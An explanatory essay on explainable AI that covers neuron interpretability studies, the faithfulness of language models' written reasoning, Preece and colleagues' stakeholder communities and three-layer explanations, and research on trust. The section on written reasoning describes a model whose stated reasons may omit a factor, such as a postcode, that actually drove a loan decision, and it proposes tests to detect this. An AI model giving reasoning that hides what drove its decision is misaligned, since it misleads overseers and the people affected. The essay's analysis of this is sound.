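Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentages preliminary, since they depend on the activation threshold and the definition of a single job. Other researchers were unconvinced. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford considered the hypothesis little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people currently understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings.

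Measurements that followed in November weaken the first objection. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), from the same company, wrote short descriptions of neurons in a related model and gave them to a second AI model. Using only a neuron's description, the second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing a passage that would activate the neuron from random text. They also found that some neurons really are mixed.

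In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both of Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" when the subject is the Gospel writer or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

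These studies have an advantage over LIME and most saliency maps because the researchers directly checked whether their interpretations were faithful to the network, by switching neurons off and measuring the effect. Such tests still need good controls, since Méloux and colleagues include causal analyses among the methods that can produce false findings.

If the results hold, "no prospect" was too pessimistic about the parts of a network, but the parts may still not add up to a readable trace. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons must stay active per token (a word or piece of a word) for the predictions of 23 open models to remain almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. MYCIN answered a user's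 WHY with one rule, whereas reading the neuron labels for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take more than three days at one label per second, even if every label were perfectly clear.

Circuit tracing can shorten the list by picking out the neurons that matter for one answer. But a person or a program then has to decide what to leave out and how to word the rest. Clancey and Swartout had to do the same with rules. So if neurons prove readable, networks would be more like expert systems than Preece and colleagues expected, and the older research would be more relevant to them.

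### Is written reasoning a trace?

Many language models now write their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer, which looks like the readable trace that neural networks lacked. For example, a model asked to assess a loan application might write that the applicant earns enough but owes too much, and then recommend refusing the loan.

A language model's stated reasoning is only loosely similar to MYCIN's explanations. MYCIN's wording came from the rule it was running, so the explanation always matched the rule. A language model has no such link between its stated reasoning and its decision. It produces that reasoning one token at a time, like any other text, and the reader sees each word but not the very large calculation behind it. The sentence about debts could be an accurate account of why the model refuses, or it could just be what people tend to write when they refuse loans.

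Lipton described an early form of this problem in 2016. Researchers had built a system in which one model chose actions in a game and another put the strategy into words. They trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, which rewarded it for sounding like a player whether or not it described what the first model was doing. Lipton warned that its explanations might not be faithful, however plausible they appeared.

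Written reasoning has one advantage over that system, which is that it can affect the result. The same model writes the reasoning and the answer, and it takes the reasoning as input when it produces the answer. The bank could test how much the reasoning matters by editing the sentence about debts and seeing whether the recommendation changes. It could also resubmit the application with only the postcode changed. If the recommendation then changes consistently while the written reasoning still mentions only income and debts, the reasoning has omitted a factor that mattered, which a rule trace would have listed among the conditions.

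## Who needs the explanation, and how the paper has been cited

In the companion paper on stakeholders, which Preece and colleagues presented in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2018, they argue that people disagree about what "explainable" and "interpretable" mean because they want explanations for different purposes. A regulator, for example, would want to know whether a bank's decision changes when the bank resubmits an application with a different postcode. The refused applicant cannot run that test, and probably wants to know something else, such as whether paying off a credit card would change the decision.

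### Four communities

Preece and colleagues sort the people who need explanations into four communities. Developers build applications and want explanations for testing and debugging. Theorists want to understand how deep neural networks work. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as computer scientists, want to know that a system is fair and that somebody is accountable for it. Users need explanations to decide whether to act on an output, or to justify having acted on it.

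The last community, users, is very broad. In the paper's example of an insurance company that uses AI to price policies, it includes the staff who operate the tool, the company's director and the clients. At the bank, the loan officer and the applicant would both be users, although only the officer can overrule the network. An earlier framework by the same five researchers separated them by defining six roles: the people who create a system, operate it, make decisions with it, are subject to those decisions, supply its data, or audit it. The six roles seem more useful for designing an explanation, and the four communities for understanding why the research literature is so divided.

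Differences between communities explain only part of the muddled vocabulary. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, a review of 33 papers, found that 29 raised transparency, explainability or a related idea without clearly distinguishing the terms. Yet their authors were writing about the same field and had much the same concern.

The split between developers and users goes back to expert systems. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of about 350 articles, describe REX, a program that explained expert systems' conclusions in a way meant to serve both groups. Its designers thought that system builders needed the actual trace of the system's reasoning, while end users needed a "reconstructive" explanation that told a coherent story. REX produced the story by matching the main steps of the trace to textbook knowledge. In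 one example, REX explains high water pressure under a concrete dam by pointing to broken drainage pipes and adding that soil eroding under the dam would break the pipes, slow the drainage and so raise the pressure.

A reconstructive explanation could leave out things the system had considered, which made it easier to follow but meant it could differ from the program's reasoning. Some builders of expert systems had therefore already accepted a mild form of the trade-off that post-hoc explanations of neural networks now involve.

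### Verification, validation and the unknown

Preece and colleagues connect the four communities to verification and validation. Developers have to see how a system works inside to verify it, which calls for transparency-based explanations. Validation is more about what the system does, so post-hoc explanations are often useful. On this view, developers and theorists will mostly want transparency, and users and ethicists will mostly want post-hoc explanations.

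They offer this link "at risk of overgeneralising", and it does have exceptions. The same paper lists LIME, a post-hoc method, among the tools developers use, and LIME exposed the faulty classifier of religious posts. An ethicist who suspects that a bank's network infers ethnicity from postcodes also has good reason to look inside it, because a simplified approximation could miss that inference.

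Both companion papers also sort cases by who knows what, which seems to me the more useful division. At the bank, the "known knowns" are the past loans that developers used to train and test the network. The "known unknowns" are new applicants of the kind the network was built to assess. "Unknown knowns" are facts that people have and the network lacks. For example, a loan officer may have heard that an applicant's employer is about to close. "Unknown unknowns" are surprises to everyone.

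Explanations probably help most with the unknown knowns. If the explanation mentions only income and debts, the officer can see that the network did not account for the closure. The network's accuracy on past loans would not reveal this. The pneumonia model also lacked a fact that doctors knew.

### Three layers

Preece and colleagues suggest a single explanation with three layers, so that each recipient can take what they need. They illustrate this with a wildlife monitoring system that has labelled an image "gorilla".

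| Layer | Purpose | Main audience | Gorilla example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Tie the explanation to the model's internal states | Developers and theorists | A saliency map of the image |
| Justification | Relate the input to the output in meaningful terms | Developers and users | Labels identifying the highlighted areas as gorilla features |
| Assurance | Give confidence in the system's general behaviour, with reference to policy | Users and ethicists | Examples showing that it does not label people as gorillas |

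Each layer has to link to the one before it. This is a sensible way to address faithfulness, because it rules out a fluent justification with no connection to the model's internal states. But the paper does not explain how to make the links. Somebody has to decide that a highlighted patch is a gorilla's brow and that a brow is a good reason for the label, which is much like the work Clancey did on MYCIN's rules.

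The assurance layer covers a danger that the other two layers would miss. After its image-labelling software produced racist output, labelling people as gorillas, Google removed gorillas from the labels. A system could give a good explanation for every real gorilla and still make that mistake about people. Even 300 images of people labelled without an error would not rule this out, because the true error rate could plausibly still be as high as 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). At that rate, a camera that photographed 3,000 hikers a year would label about 30 of them as gorillas.

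The layers are a conceptual proposal, and the paper includes no user study. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) offers some support for the premise. It is an interview study at the company developing LungX, a system that looks for signs of COVID-19 and other lung disease in chest X-rays. The researchers found that the closer people worked with the model, the more accurate an explanation they needed. Patients were likely to need something easier to follow, even if it was less accurate. Radiologists needed explanations that were both accurate and easy to follow, because they had to rely on the system and explain their decisions to patients.

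One of the company's medical annotators said that you could ask a colleague to explain a pneumonia diagnosis, but "I can't really ask the network". LungX drew boxes around suspicious regions to show where it had found something, but its users could not ask a follow-up question. MYCIN's users could do so by typing WHY again.

One gap in the study is that the researchers inferred the needs of hospital doctors and patients from interviews with the company's staff. Preece and colleagues complained in 2018 that users were barely represented in the literature. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) confirmed this, finding that most papers considered only developers and an undefined lay "user".

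Researchers have paid users more attention since then. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022) reviews research on what end users want, including explanations that are complete and up to date. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), the IEEE standards project P7001 has separate transparency scales for end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses, but none for theorists, who wrote much of the early literature.

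### The warning of another AI Winter

Preece and colleagues end the stakeholder paper by warning that failure to satisfy users, whom they call the most influential of the four communities, would be the most likely cause of another "AI Winter", a period in which investment dries up. In the companion paper on public sector decisions, they write that the winter of the late 1980s came because AI disappointed its users. Its technical performance was often high, they say, but it had fewer worthwhile applications than developers and investors had hoped.

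More than a billion people use AI in 2026, and they began using it before anyone had solved the problem of explaining deep neural networks. This is fairly strong evidence that a technology can satisfy a great many users without good explanations. A later collapse is still possible, since expert systems were also popular before they declined. But poor explanations would be only one possible cause and, judging by the history of expert systems, cost and maintenance could matter more.

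The number of users also leaves out some of the people the warning was about. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, but a loan applicant, who is also a user in Preece's sense, did not choose the bank's network and may not know it exists. The bank could profit from the network for years even if its explanations were useless to every applicant it refused. A legal right like the one the European court upheld in 2025 is likely to help these people more than the threat of lost investment.

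### Can proven performance replace explanation?

Many people would accept an unexplained system if it had a good enough record. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that AI need not explain itself because people cannot explain their own neural processes. He is right about neural processes, but the argument is weaker than it seems because people can usually still give reasons for their decisions. A loan officer, for example, can usually give a reason that a manager or an applicant can check and dispute.

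The comparison with medicine is more persuasive. Doctors prescribe paracetamol and the diabetes drug metformin without fully knowing how they work, because trials and experience show that the drugs are effective. In the public sector paper, Preece and colleagues partly agree. "Transparency is not always a significant issue," they write, and they suggest that trusted bodies could recommend AI systems to public services based on evidence that the systems work. They add that a proven system may still fail in a new setting, so organisations have to keep checking its results. They also want the evidence to cover a system's effects on the organisation and the public, as well as the accuracy of its outputs.

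Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, examined 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable. They found no consensus and no trend over the six years the publications covered. One camp follows the philosopher Alex London, who puts accuracy first, and the other follows Luciano Floridi, who would add explainability to the established principles of medical ethics.

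Critics of the drug comparison say that the results of a drug trial usually carry over to other hospitals, whereas an AI model's results may not. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it was unable to grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. This is a good argument for testing a model wherever it will be used, but a weaker one for explanation, since a local trial would have revealed the problem without an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen similarly reply that doctors can compare a patient with the people in a model's training data even if the model is a black box.

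Blackman and Veerapen also give a mathematical argument that requiring explainability can never improve the best achievable performance. If A is the set of all algorithms for a task, E is the set of explainable ones, and P measures performance, then

max P(a) over E ≤ max P(a) over A,

because every member of E is also in A. The inequality is correct, but the two sides may be equal, and it compares the best possible algorithms, which developers may never find. A lot also depends on what P measures. If it measures how well a doctor does with the algorithm's help, a good explanation might raise it, and the best algorithm in A could turn out to be an explainable one.

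They conclude that the case against black boxes that act autonomously is compelling, but they see no general objection to a doctor using one alongside other evidence. They complain that many writers confuse the two situations. At the bank, which situation applied would depend on how often the loan officer disagreed with the network.

A network's performance is a good reason for the bank to adopt it, but does little for the applicants it gets wrong. If the network is right about 95 of every 100 applicants, the other five cannot use that figure to show that it was wrong about them. They need information about their own cases, which the evidence base that Preece and colleagues propose would not supply.

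### Do explanations improve decisions?

An explanation can help those five applicants only if somebody makes a better decision after reading it. Vilone and Longo review experiments with mixed results. In one, people used a simple formula to make predictions, and they could work out its answers more easily when it had two inputs than when it had eight. But when the researchers displayed the formula's weights, people became worse at noticing unusual cases and correcting its mistakes. The full transparency that a developer wants may therefore distract a user, as Preece and colleagues had warned.

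In another experiment, an automated aid indicated whether a photograph contained a camouflaged soldier. People who saw it make mistakes began to distrust even reliable aids, unless they were told why the mistakes had happened. The explanation was useful because the aid was reliable, but it could do harm if it restored confidence in an unreliable one.

Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell an AI system's accurate predictions from its inaccurate ones, and were sometimes misled. They cite it against the common assumption that clinicians will correct a system's errors if they see its explanations.

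In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea in May and June 2026, asking each to rate a system they had used. Trust was more strongly associated with how accurate people thought the system was (a coefficient of 0.492) than with how well they felt they understood it (0.388). A coefficient of 0.5 would mean that people who rated accuracy or understanding one standard deviation higher tended to rate trust half a standard deviation higher, other ratings being equal.

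Rehman also traced a path from explanation to reliance. People who found a system more explainable felt they understood it better, those who understood it trusted it more, those who trusted it were more confident that their trust was appropriate, and those who were confident relied on it more. Multiplying the four coefficients gives the strength of the whole path:

0.349 × 0.388 × 0.631 × 0.600 ≈ 0.051.

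The association is small. The first step was also much weaker for people who knew little about AI (0.156) than for those who knew a lot (0.541), which is discouraging if explanations are meant to help the general public.

The survey cannot show whether anyone made good decisions, because the respondents, mostly students and people early in their careers, rated their own understanding and judgment. Someone who trusts a system too much may well feel that their trust is appropriate. The results also do not contradict the 1980 survey, in which physicians answered questions about an imagined system.

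Rehman cites earlier experiments on the harder question, some of which found that explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers without making their judgments more accurate. Other research suggests that explanations help mainly when they let people check whether an answer is correct. This would account for LIME's success with the religious posts, where a developer could see at once that the word "Posting" had nothing to do with atheism. It also counts in favour of MYCIN's reply "You said so", because the physician then knew which answer to check against the laboratory report.

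### The citation record

Cardiff University's repository page for Preece's article, as stored in January 2026, lists 107 Scopus citations, or roughly 14 a year since publication. That is a respectable number, but it does not show what other researchers took from the article or whether it influenced their work.

In their review, Vilone and Longo cite the article for at least four points. These are that publications on explainability have increased, what "algorithmic transparency" means, that "why" and "how" are the two most common questions about a model, and that there are three classes of method for evaluating explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed those three classes in 2017, so on that point Vilone and Longo were citing the article as a summary of earlier work.

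The point about "why" and "how" is the closest of the four to Preece's theme, since both questions come from expert systems. None of the four includes the argument that the older research offers a way forward. Vilone and Longo make a similar recommendation, to combine neural networks with the older kind of explicit reasoning, but they cite other work for it.

Some apparent citations of the article actually refer to papers Preece co-wrote the same year. Liao and Varshney's *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), for example, lists the stakeholder paper. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites "Preece et al., 2018" for the point that explanations have a varied audience, which comes from the joint papers.
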